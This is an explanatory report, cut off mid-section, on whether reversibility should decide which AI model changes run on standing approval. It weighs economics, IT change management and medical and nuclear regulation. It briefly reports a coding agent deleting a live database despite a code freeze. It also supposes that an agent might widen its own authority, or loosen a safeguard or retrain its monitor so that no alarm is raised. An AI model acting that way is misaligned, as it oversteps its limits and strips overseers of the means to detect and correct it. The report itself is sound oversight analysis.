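# Reversibility and rollback as criteria for pre-authorizing changes to AI models

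## Pre-approved changes, case-by-case review and what it means to undo a change

Developers change AI models continually, both before and after release. A model change is any alteration to weights, prompts, safeguards, tools, memory or access that affects what an AI system does or who can use it. There are two basic ways to approve such changes. In case-by-case review, a human decides on each proposed change before it takes effect. Under pre-authorization, the developer approves a described class of changes in advance, and changes in that class then need no further human decision. Reversibility is one possible criterion for choosing between the two. The developer would pre-authorize changes it can cleanly undo and keep human review for the rest.

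Suppose a developer's AI research agent, a model that plans and runs experiments with software tools, makes two proposals on the same day. The first is to fine-tune a model that customers already use. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. This model is a hosted deployment, meaning that users reach it through servers run by the developer or its partners, and the weights stay on those servers. The second proposal is to publish the weights of another model for anyone to download and run, which would make it an open-weights model. Only one qualified person is free that day, and she has time to study one proposal properly.

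Most people would probably assign her the publication because it can't be taken back. This is a simple form of the reversibility rule. The developer could instead sort the proposals by their declared scope and severity, meaning how much each one touches and how bad a failure would be. Or it could refuse standing approval to both and require new evidence for each, in which case one of them would have to wait.

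### The shortage of reviewers

The example matters only if developers are short of reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed public figures on this in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, put the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise came within five months. Anthropic's scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" refers to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In the areas it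 measured, Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using a prototype index it built from internal records such as Slack messages. The figures measure shares of work, not numbers of proposed model changes, and an agent could lead a lot of data cleaning without ever proposing to change a deployed model. Little outside evidence confirms them so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

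Anthropic's figures on oversight are more relevant to the reviewer's problem. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to humans. These figures give an idea of how much people look at compared with how much agents do, but this is not case-by-case review in the sense given above, because software makes nearly all of the decisions.

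A workplace study that Anthropic published in the autumn supports the same conclusion. Its agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The 80% includes time spent waiting for instructions and feedback as well as approvals, and an agent sitting idle may not matter much. But in software, where the work is furthest along, review seems to be the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by June. Rai's *Anthropic's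 internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing a stock-market filing, reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase and its engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing.

Whether oversight can keep up with automated research is still an open empirical question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to help answer it, because existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks and may not show what happens to oversight in practice.

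### How IT departments sort changes

Organizations that run large computer systems faced a milder form of this problem long ago, and many adopted the scheme in ITIL, a widely used guide to managing IT services. Under ITIL, staff classify changes as standard, normal or emergency.

A standard change is one that is authorized in advance. Splunk's *Change Management for IT* gives the example of a minor update to users' operating systems. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's guide to its own procedures, lists the requirements: a defined trigger for the request; tasks that are well known, documented and proven; authority given in advance; and a risk that is usually low. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a commercial change-tracking product, adds that standard changes are frequent, follow repeatable steps and have a proven history of success. They therefore skip peer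 approval and the change advisory board, the panel that advises on riskier changes.

Normal changes go through the full process of scheduling, assessment and authorization. The effort varies with the risk, and a board does not always make the decision. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, which follows the newer ITIL 4, recommends delegating authority to peer reviewers or even automated tests to avoid slowing changes down. A change authorized by a test alone no longer receives case-by-case review in the strict sense. Emergency changes are those that staff must make as soon as possible, for instance to resolve a major incident.

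A standing approval consists mostly of a description of the changes it covers. For an AI model, it might cover fine-tuning a named model for customer support, provided the developer saves the current weights first, uses data from listed sources and a fixed training procedure, and releases the result to a stated share of users. A proposal that departs from any of these terms goes to a human for review.

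The idea of a standard change fits AI models awkwardly in one respect. A change becomes standard through repetition, because the thousandth installation of a patch is very like the first. Repeating a fine-tuning procedure with new data produces a new model whose behaviour nobody has yet observed, so a proven procedure can still produce an untested model. Metro State's list also doesn't require that staff be able to undo the change, though ease of recovery may contribute to a judgement that the risk is low. Those who favour reversibility as the criterion for AI models would accept assurance that the developer can recover if a change goes badly, instead of requiring evidence that it will go well. This idea has a long history in the economics of keeping options open.

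Rollback, which means putting an earlier version back into service, is itself a model change, so it needs authorization too. Statement 36 of the Australian government's AI standard advises agencies to automate rollback to the last stable version for critical failures that they have defined beforehand. For any other failure, a human has to analyse the problem and decide what to do next. This is the least controversial kind of pre-authorization because it covers only returns to a version that the agency has already run.

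### Model changes in order of reach

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains an admittedly simplified picture of how developers make a model. They first pretrain it on a very large body of data, and then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out particular abilities. The changes that matter here mostly come after pretraining. Arranged by how far their effects can travel, the main ones are:

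1. A prompt edit. The developer rewrites the standing instructions that accompany every request, and the weights stay as they were.
2. A new safeguard threshold. Many systems include a classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for danger, and the threshold is the score at which the system refuses. Moving it makes the same model more or less permissive.
3. A fine-tune, which produces a new set of weights.
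4. A reinforcement-learning run. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. The developer chooses the score and not the behaviour, so the result is often harder to foresee.
5. Internal deployment. The developer's own staff and agents start to use the model, perhaps with access to the company's code.
6. A public hosted release, which lets outsiders use the model but not copy its weights.
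7. Publication of the weights.

The first four items on the list change what the system does, and the last three change who can use it. New tools, a longer memory or wider access to other systems could go almost anywhere on the list, depending on what they connect the model to.

A change's reach doesn't determine its severity, and the order holds only when each change is considered on its own. A one-line prompt edit to a popular service affects every user within minutes, while a model trained in a large reinforcement-learning run may sit on a disk and affect nobody. If a classifier is the only safeguard keeping the public from using a dangerous ability, the threshold in the second item may deserve more attention than most fine-tunes.

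### What counts as undoing a change

Engineers use "rollback" for both the act of switching back and the successful result. Here it means only the act. Restoration is a return to the earlier state with nothing left over that matters, and residue is any effect of the change that remains after rollback. A developer can carry out a rollback flawlessly and still have a good deal of residue.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines restoration for the actions of AI agents that use software tools. Adapted for this report, that definition requires three things.

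To undo a change, the developer must have a full record of the earlier state. For a model, this begins with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The record must also cover the prompts, safeguards, tools and settings around the weights, because they affect how the system behaves. *Statement 25* of the Australian standard requires agencies to keep their models under version control, and it suggests recording details such as the versions of the datasets, the training settings and the software tools that compiled the model. It also recommends that agencies set up a way to return to historical models.

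The party responsible must also be able to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. A developer with its own servers can usually do this, but a developer that needs a cloud partner's consent to switch versions cannot. Neither can a team that has a perfect backup but lacks permission to install it.

Finally, the change must be undone before any outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. This condition is the hardest to meet, because restoring a backup cannot reverse what outsiders have already learned or done. Applied literally, it would exclude nearly every change that customers encounter, so a workable rule probably has to tolerate some lasting effects. Deciding how much to tolerate requires a judgement about harm, which brings severity back into a rule that was meant to work without it.

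Compensation and fixing forward resemble restoration but offer less. Compensation makes up for an effect that the developer cannot undo. If a changed model overcharges customers of a billing service, refunds return the money, but some customers will have gone a week without it, and a few may have missed a rent payment. Fixing forward means repairing a fault with a further change instead of restoring the earlier version. For example, if a fine-tune leaves a model curt, the developer might add a line to its prompt asking for courtesy. Fixing forward is sometimes better, particularly if the earlier version had a worse fault, but the option to fix forward is a weak reason to pre-authorize a change. Restoration returns the model to a state the developer has already observed, whereas a repair is another untried change that may also fail.

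The agent's fine-tune involves two changes, training the new weights and serving them to customers. Training meets all three conditions, provided that the run has no outside effects, because it writes a new file without replacing the old one and no outsider has encountered the result. When the developer serves the new weights, it still has its record and controls its servers, but the third condition fails once a customer reads an answer. Often the lasting effect will be trivial, such as a slightly different summary of a document. But if a customer has built faulty code from the new model into a product, restoring the old weights won't fix that code. The undo window, the period in which rollback still restores the earlier state or comes acceptably close, therefore begins to close when customers start using the new weights.

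Publishing a model's weights fails the conditions sooner and more completely. It is a one-way step, meaning that the developer cannot restore the earlier state, in which nobody outside held the weights. That state is easy to record, but restoring it would require everyone with a copy to delete it, and the developer can neither find all of those people nor compel them to do so. The third condition also fails once someone has downloaded the weights. The developer can take down the download page, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. It can fix forward by publishing a corrected model, but the first one will continue to circulate.

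Under this rule, the reviewer studies the publication and the fine-tune goes ahead, at least as far as training and perhaps a small release. This seems right partly because the example pairs a routine fine-tune with a consequential publication. Suppose instead that the fine-tune would remove a widely used model's refusals to help with cyberattacks, and that the weights to be published belong to a small model no better than dozens already free to download. Under the three conditions, the result is the same. The reviewer would study the harmless release, and the fine-tune, which most needed her review, would go ahead on standing approval.

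## The case for pre-approving only what can be undone

Defenders of the rule can avoid that last result by treating reversibility as a matter of degree and measuring it by the loss that would remain after rollback. The harmless publication then needs little attention, since a mistake would do almost no harm even though it would be permanent. The fine-tune that removes refusals needs much more, because anyone who used the model for an attack before the rollback would keep what they had stolen. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about such reasoning, also defines reversibility by degree, based on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far a deliberate effort could reverse them.

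### Keeping a choice open

The main argument for special care with irreversible steps comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more has a reason to hold back from an irreversible step, even if its expected benefits look favourable today. Fisher (1997) restated the argument in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

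Suppose a planner can either preserve a tract of land or develop it, and faces this choice in each of two periods. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in either state, but the planner will find out at the start of the second period. Let B1(0) be the first-period benefit of preserving the land and B1(1) the benefit of developing it. The second-period benefits are B2(0, θ) and B2(1, θ), where θ stands for whatever the planner doesn't yet know. E means the expected value, the average over the possible values of θ weighted by their probabilities. The planner can then compare three plans:

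- Develop now: B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)]. This leaves nothing to decide in the second period.
- Preserve now and decide again after learning θ: B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}].
- Preserve now but settle the second-period choice in advance: B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}.

A planner who decides after learning θ can always do what they would have settled on in advance, and will sometimes do better. Deciding later is therefore worth at least as much as settling the matter early, and the difference between the two is the option value:

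E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}] − max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]} ≥ 0

A planner who develops now gives up this amount. Fisher admits that cost-benefit analysts, himself included, long left it out because they replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected values. The argument needs only uncertainty, a permanent step and the prospect of learning, so it holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

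Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose that publishing now brings a benefit of 2 in the first period. In the second period, publication is worth 10 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 people find serious ways to misuse the model and publication is worth −20. Withholding the weights is worth 0 in both periods. Publishing now has an expected value of 2 + 8 − 4 = 6, while committing now to publish in the second period has an expected value of only 4, so a comparison that ignores learning favours immediate publication. But if the developer will know by the second period whether the misuse is real, it should wait, because it can then publish only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option value is 8 − 4 = 4, and publishing immediately would be better only if the first-period benefit exceeded 4.

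Now suppose the developer could withdraw the weights without loss when it discovered the misuse. Publishing now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, and waiting would still be worth 8. Publishing first would no longer rule out withholding the weights later, so the argument for delay would disappear. Published weights can't be withdrawn this way, but a prompt edit on a hosted model comes fairly close to being reversible without loss. This is the theoretical basis for treating the two kinds of change differently.

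The option-value argument for reviewing irreversible changes depends on the developer learning something before deciding. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary element, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If a proposal sits in a queue for a month while nobody studies the model, the delay achieves nothing. The argument therefore supports review only to the extent that the review, or events during it, would reveal something that could change the decision.

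### What a review is worth

Jeff Bezos made a version of this argument for companies in his 2015 letter to Amazon shareholders. He called irreversible or nearly irreversible decisions one-way doors and said that companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. He said that most decisions are two-way doors, which a company can go back through if it dislikes the result, and that individuals or small groups with good judgement should make these quickly. He thought that large organizations tend to use the same slow process for both kinds, and that this makes them less inventive and slower to act. In the following year's letter, he added that being wrong about a reversible decision matters little.

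Whether to pre-approve a model change depends on how much harm it would do if it were faulty. Suppose a proposed change has a 95% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of being faulty. A review lowers the payoff by 2 and catches 80% of faults. When it catches one, the developer drops the change and loses only those 2. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never reject a good change.

If a fault causes a loss of 100 that nobody can reverse, the change is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 without review. With review it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 6.5, so review is worthwhile. If rollback limits the loss to 10, the change is worth 9.0 without review and 7.4 with it. The reviewer still catches most of the faults, but the loss this prevents is too small to justify her time.

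Let L be the loss that remains after a fault and any rollback. Review prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × L = 0.04L and costs 2, so it is worthwhile when L is greater than 50.

| Type of change | Loss from a fault after any rollback | Value without review | Value with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with a serious fault | 100 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Reversible, but rollback leaves much of the harm | 60 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
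| Break-even case | 50 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversible, and rollback leaves little harm | 10 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Permanent, with a trivial fault | 5 | 9.25 | 7.45 |

Whether a change needs review depends on the loss that would remain after rollback, and the label "reversible" is a poor guide to that loss. A developer that relied on the label would skip a worthwhile review when the remaining loss is 60 and conduct a wasteful one when a permanent fault causes a loss of only 5. A later letter to Amazon shareholders allows for this by defining a two-way door as a decision after which the company can return to where it was with few if any ramifications.

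In general, review is worthwhile when L is greater than the cost of review divided by the product of the fault rate and the catch rate, so the threshold changes with all three. If only 1% of changes were faulty, the threshold would rise from 50 to 250, and at a fault rate of 20% it would fall to 12.5. A developer that sorts changes by reversibility alone therefore assumes that fault rates are similar across classes of change.

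Rollback can also fail, perhaps because nobody notices the fault in time. A rollback that usually works is enough for an ordinary product fault but far from enough for a catastrophic one. If a successful rollback leaves a loss of 10 and a failed one leaves a loss of 100, rollback has to succeed more than about 56% of the time to keep the expected loss below 50. If a failed rollback instead leaves a loss of 10,000, it has to succeed more than about 99.6% of the time.

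The case for the rule is stronger when reviewers are scarce. Suppose there is time to review only ten of a hundred proposals, of which ten could cause a permanent loss of 100 and ninety could cause a loss of 10 after rollback. Each review of a serious proposal prevents an expected loss of 4, so reviewing those ten prevents 40 and takes reviewer time worth 20. Ten reviews chosen at random would prevent only 7.6 on average, and reviewing all hundred proposals would prevent 76 but take time worth 200. These numbers are invented, and the example depends on someone being able to tell the two groups apart beforehand. Under those conditions, a developer might reasonably leave the ninety reversible proposals unread.

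Two features of Bezos's letter limit its support for this case. People still make his two-way decisions, whereas pre-authorization removes the fresh human decision. He also says little about the opposite mistake, rushing through a one-way door, beyond a footnote in which he concedes some survivorship bias and remarks that companies with this habit go extinct before they get large. That may be true when a company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. But a developer that publishes dangerous weights could prosper while other people bear the harm, so the market may not correct the habit.

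### Faults that appear only in use

A reviewer can catch only what she or her tests can detect beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, a view the company took after it had to pause internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI recommends iterative deployment, in which the developer starts with limited access, watches the model closely, keeps the ability to pause or roll back, and turns observed failures into new tests before widening access.

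In the worked example, if poorer tests meant that reviewers caught 40% of faults instead of 80%, the break-even loss would double to 100. A change with a permanent loss of 100 would then be worth 4.5 whether or not anyone reviewed it. Poorer tests matter little when the developer can withdraw the change once a fault appears, but they are a problem when the change can't be undone.

The best response is probably to take a reversible step first, such as offering the model as a hosted deployment for a few months before publishing its weights. In the publication example, if this trial earns 1 in the first period and reveals whether the misuse is real, it is worth 1 + 8 = 9, compared with 6 for immediate publication. But the trial might not reveal the relevant misuse, because people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which hosted users generally can't do.

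Iterative deployment is a reason to pre-authorize limited, monitored releases, but it gives weaker support to standing approval for all reversible changes. OpenAI still regards evaluation before deployment as essential, and it recommends a small release under close watch. A developer that gave every reversible change to all its users at once would also learn from use, but any faults would affect many more people.

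### Two security designs that use the criterion

The clearest recent uses of reversibility as a criterion come from computer security, where software often has to respond faster than a person can. These criteria apply to actions by AI agents, such as blocking a network address or quarantining an inbox, and were not designed for approving new versions of a model.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action:

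- consequence, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong
- reversibility, whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- time-criticality, how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs for review
- verifiability, whether a check independent of the acting model exists
- adversarial exposure, whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or whether the action touches the training data, weights or checks themselves

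Ghanem ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". An accountable person sets what Ghanem calls an action envelope, a described class of actions with limits on each. The agent may act within the envelope at machine speed, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. An action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent may not take it.

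He supports the ranking with an incident from 2025, in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its users had declared a code freeze. The platform's operators recovered the data from a snapshot. The deletion was irreversible as far as the agent was concerned, and it could be undone only because somebody had set up the snapshot beforehand. Developers can therefore make more changes reversible by investing in the means of recovery.

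Ghanem ranks reversibility first among his criteria but doesn't treat it as sufficient. An action qualifies for full autonomy only if it is quick and automatic to undo, has low consequences, has an independent check and is hard for an attacker to influence. Sorting security alerts qualifies, while blocking an address with automatic expiry gets the more limited autonomy of an envelope.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that detects intruders moving through a company's network. The system may gather information freely, and it may take reversible measures, such as ending a live session, without human approval once a second AI agent has checked the evidence. Irreversible measures need a human's approval, and the system must write a rollback script for every action it proposes. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since it also states that any configuration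 change needs human approval, and some reversible measures are presumably configuration changes.

The two designs also differ on a basic case, disconnecting a host (a machine on the network). Vallabhaneni and colleagues list this among the irreversible measures. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a host within its envelope if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. Both positions are sensible for some networks, which suggests that classifying an action requires knowing what it would interrupt and how recovery works.

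Neither work provides evidence that the criterion reduces harm. Ghanem's article is conceptual and includes no experiment. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how accurately their system detects intruders and how fast it responds, but they give no figures on how often its rollback scripts succeed.

### Whether the rule carries over to model changes

In one respect, a model change suits the rule better than most actions do, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the old weights. For example, Vallabhaneni and colleagues run their decision-making model as a separate service with numbered versions, and operators can replace a degraded version by changing a single setting.

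Even so, they require every new version to pass a regression test before it enters service, however easily the old one can be restored. The test checks that the share of known attacks the new version detects has not fallen below a set minimum. Ghanem goes further and always has humans decide whether to retrain or replace a model that performs any role in his scheme. For a model that detects attacks, he also wants an independent evaluation and planted markers that would reveal poisoned training data. Both designs apply a stricter standard to changes in the model than to the model's own actions.

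One good reason for the difference is that wrongly blocking an address is a single mistake, while a faulty model keeps making mistakes until somebody notices. The loss therefore depends on how long the model stays in service. If a fault causes an unrecoverable loss of 2 an hour, the total passes the break-even loss of 50 after 25 hours, even if switching back takes a second. Another reason is that a model change can make faults harder to notice. An agent that loosens a safeguard's threshold, or retrains the monitor that watches for failures, may remove the alarm that would have triggered the rollback.

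The rule can still apply in a restricted form. Ghanem's restriction applies to models that perform a role, and an experimental model that nobody uses performs none, so a developer could reasonably pre-authorize most training runs that have no outside effects. The closest parallel to a model release in his scheme is a software patch that has passed its tests and goes to a small group of users first, with automatic rollback, which he allows without a fresh human decision. The earlier example of a standing approval for customer-support fine-tunes fits this pattern if the changes do not alter the monitors. The comparison is imperfect because much of what matters in a chatbot's behaviour cannot be tested against definite right answers, as a patch can. A model release should therefore start with a smaller group of users and a longer observation period than a patch.

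A human reviewer should still decide on changes to safeguards, monitors, the rollback system and the terms of the standing approval. Otherwise an agent could widen its own authority through a series of steps that each looked easy to undo. Ghanem likewise reserves any change to the envelope for people.

### When waiting is the mistake

In the land example, preserving the land leaves both choices open, but waiting often doesn't have that effect in security. Suppose attackers have found a way around a hosted model's safeguards, and an agent proposes a fine-tune that would stop them. The attackers keep working while the proposal waits for review, and approving it later won't undo what they have done, so the delay is itself partly irreversible. Ghanem therefore counts delay that benefits an attacker as a reason for more autonomy.

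If waiting for review reduces a change's value by 5, on top of the 2 for the review itself, the break-even loss rises from 50 to 175. A change whose fault would cause a permanent loss of 100 would then be worth 1.5 with review and 4.5 without, so the developer should make it immediately, even though it can't be undone.

Defenders of the rule reply, fairly convincingly, that the developer can make the human decision earlier by approving a class of urgent fixes before any attack occurs. It can also let the agent take a temporary measure, such as suspending the affected feature for a few hours, while a person studies the permanent fix. The suspension will annoy customers, but the developer can lift it. This doesn't help when the only effective remedy is urgent and permanent. In that case Ghanem would not let the agent apply it, which is safe only if someone on call can decide in time.

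### How far the economic argument extends

Economists have also found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour holding back. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect different amounts of information before their next choice. When the first choice is all-or-nothing and permanent, expecting better information always makes the permanent step less attractive, a result Epstein considered trivial. It also holds in his example of a planner who can pave any amount of farmland for highways but can't turn a highway back into a farm.

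The effect becomes uncertain in his model of savings. Because spending wealth is irreversible, people have a reason to save more when they will soon know more about investment returns. But better information also makes their savings more useful, so they can worry less and spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly a person avoids gambles with a given share of their wealth. People save more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it hires workers.

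Later work hasn't removed the ambiguity. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use might cause damage later. They found that scientific progress justifies cutting its use early only if people's prudence, roughly how strongly they tend to save against uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

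These results weaken the reversibility rule less than they might appear to. The effect holds for publishing a particular set of weights, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice, provided that waiting keeps the choice open. It is in doubt mainly for choices of amount, such as how large a training run to pay for or how many customers to serve. For these, a developer can use the break-even calculation, which doesn't depend on the option-value argument. Even where the effect holds, it only adds a reason to wait, which a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh.

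A more basic objection is that nothing is fully reversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that, because time runs in one direction, "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible". For example, a customer who waits ten minutes for a faulty model to recover cannot get that time back.

Sunstein didn't conclude that irreversibility is a useless criterion. In an earlier work on environmental law, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He also proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harms, so he evidently didn't think irreversibility was enough on its own. For model changes, the practical answer is to limit the loss that may remain after rollback and pre-authorize only the classes of change that stay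 below that limit. The ten lost minutes would then count as a small loss. But someone has to estimate the loss before the change takes effect, so the rule still depends on a judgement of severity.

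## The case for judging changes by declared scope and severity

If someone has to estimate severity anyway, a developer could base the rule on that estimate. The developer would pre-authorize a change if it had described the change beforehand, agreed on how to test it and set a bound on the harm it could do. Whether the change could be undone would be secondary. US regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants already work this way, and the European Union's AI Act includes a version of the rule.

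### Change control plans for medical devices

Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized a medical device, the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for manufacturers of AI software, who want to retrain it as new data arrive. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a set of future changes together with the device. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan and can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again.

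The FDA explained the three parts such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition of the guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarized the new edition in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, and the main provisions they describe match those of 2024.

The description of modifications lists each intended change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind and accepting the same type of image from another make of scanner. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether a person or the software itself will make the updates.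 The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of these updates.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data from the model's developers. If a retrained model fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and must not implement the change.

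In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests will control the risks, and considers how the changes interact and their cumulative effect. Cumulative effects matter because a series of small losses can go unnoticed. Suppose each update may lower a device's detection rate by up to 2 percentage points compared with the previous version. Four updates that each lowered the rate by 1.5 points would all pass, but the device would end up 6 points worse than the original. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the latest one. A developer whose agents propose many small model changes would need the same safeguard.

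In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

Suppose the original detects 92% of episodes and the margin is 2 points. A retrained model that detects 91.5% in testing is within the margin, but the manufacturer also has to allow for chance. A common method is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the interval runs from −1.6 to +0.6 points, all of it lies above −2 and the model passes. With a smaller test set, the same half-point drop might have an interval from −2.6 to +1.6. The model would then fail, because the manufacturer has to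 show that the harm is within the margin and the evidence would be too weak to do so.

In the FDA's example, the retrained model produces significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases it without a new application.

The FDA then describes a change outside the plan. The manufacturer retrains the model to improve its sensitivity and finds that neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate has changed, but that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. Nothing in the tests suggests that the device has become worse, but it still needs a new application because the plan didn't include prediction or a method for testing it.

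If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Most changes to the plan itself also need new authorization. People therefore still decide the limits on what can change, much as Ghanem lets only people change an action envelope.

The FDA says very little about returning to an earlier version. In the 2024 edition, the subject comes up in an appendix of example questions for manufacturers, where the last question about monitoring is whether there will be criteria or a plan to roll back an update and reset devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The FDA notes that not every question will apply to every device. Brown and Szewczyk include rollback criteria among the update procedures a manufacturer should provide under the 2025 edition, which sounds somewhat firmer. But they don't describe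 rollback as a condition for including a change in a plan, and the 2024 edition doesn't make it one. The FDA uses the earlier version mainly as a benchmark for testing the new one.

### The European and nuclear versions

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts a change from counting as substantial if the provider determined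 it at the time of the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can write and approve its own list of predetermined changes. The FDA, by contrast, examines a manufacturer's plan before any change takes place. The European version may therefore prove weaker, but there is no experience of it yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

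The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets criteria for judging changes instead of requiring a list of them in advance. An operator may change its plant or procedures without a licence amendment if the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria refer to the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. Four cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of an accident already analysed, in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, or in the consequences of either. Two cover the possibility of an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result. The other two protect the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material and the calculation methods used in the analysis.

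Engineers can often put a number on "minimal". *NEI 96-07*, industry guidance endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the currently calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 300 units and the calculated dose is 50, the operator may add up to 25 units. Repeated changes could still use up the gap, so the total dose must also stay below a guideline value for that type of accident, which is lower than the limit. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change and reports to the Commission at least every two years.

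None of the eight criteria concerns whether the operator can reverse the change. The rule offers AI developers a way to handle changes that nobody thought to list. A developer could analyse how a hosted model might cause serious harm, in a structured argument called a safety case, and then pre-authorize any change that leaves its conclusions intact. But the nuclear rule works because the operator already has an inventory of possible accidents, with a calculated radiation dose for many of them. An AI developer would have to produce the equivalent first.

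### Two counterexamples to a pure reversibility rule

The main argument for scope and severity is that reversibility alone gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case.

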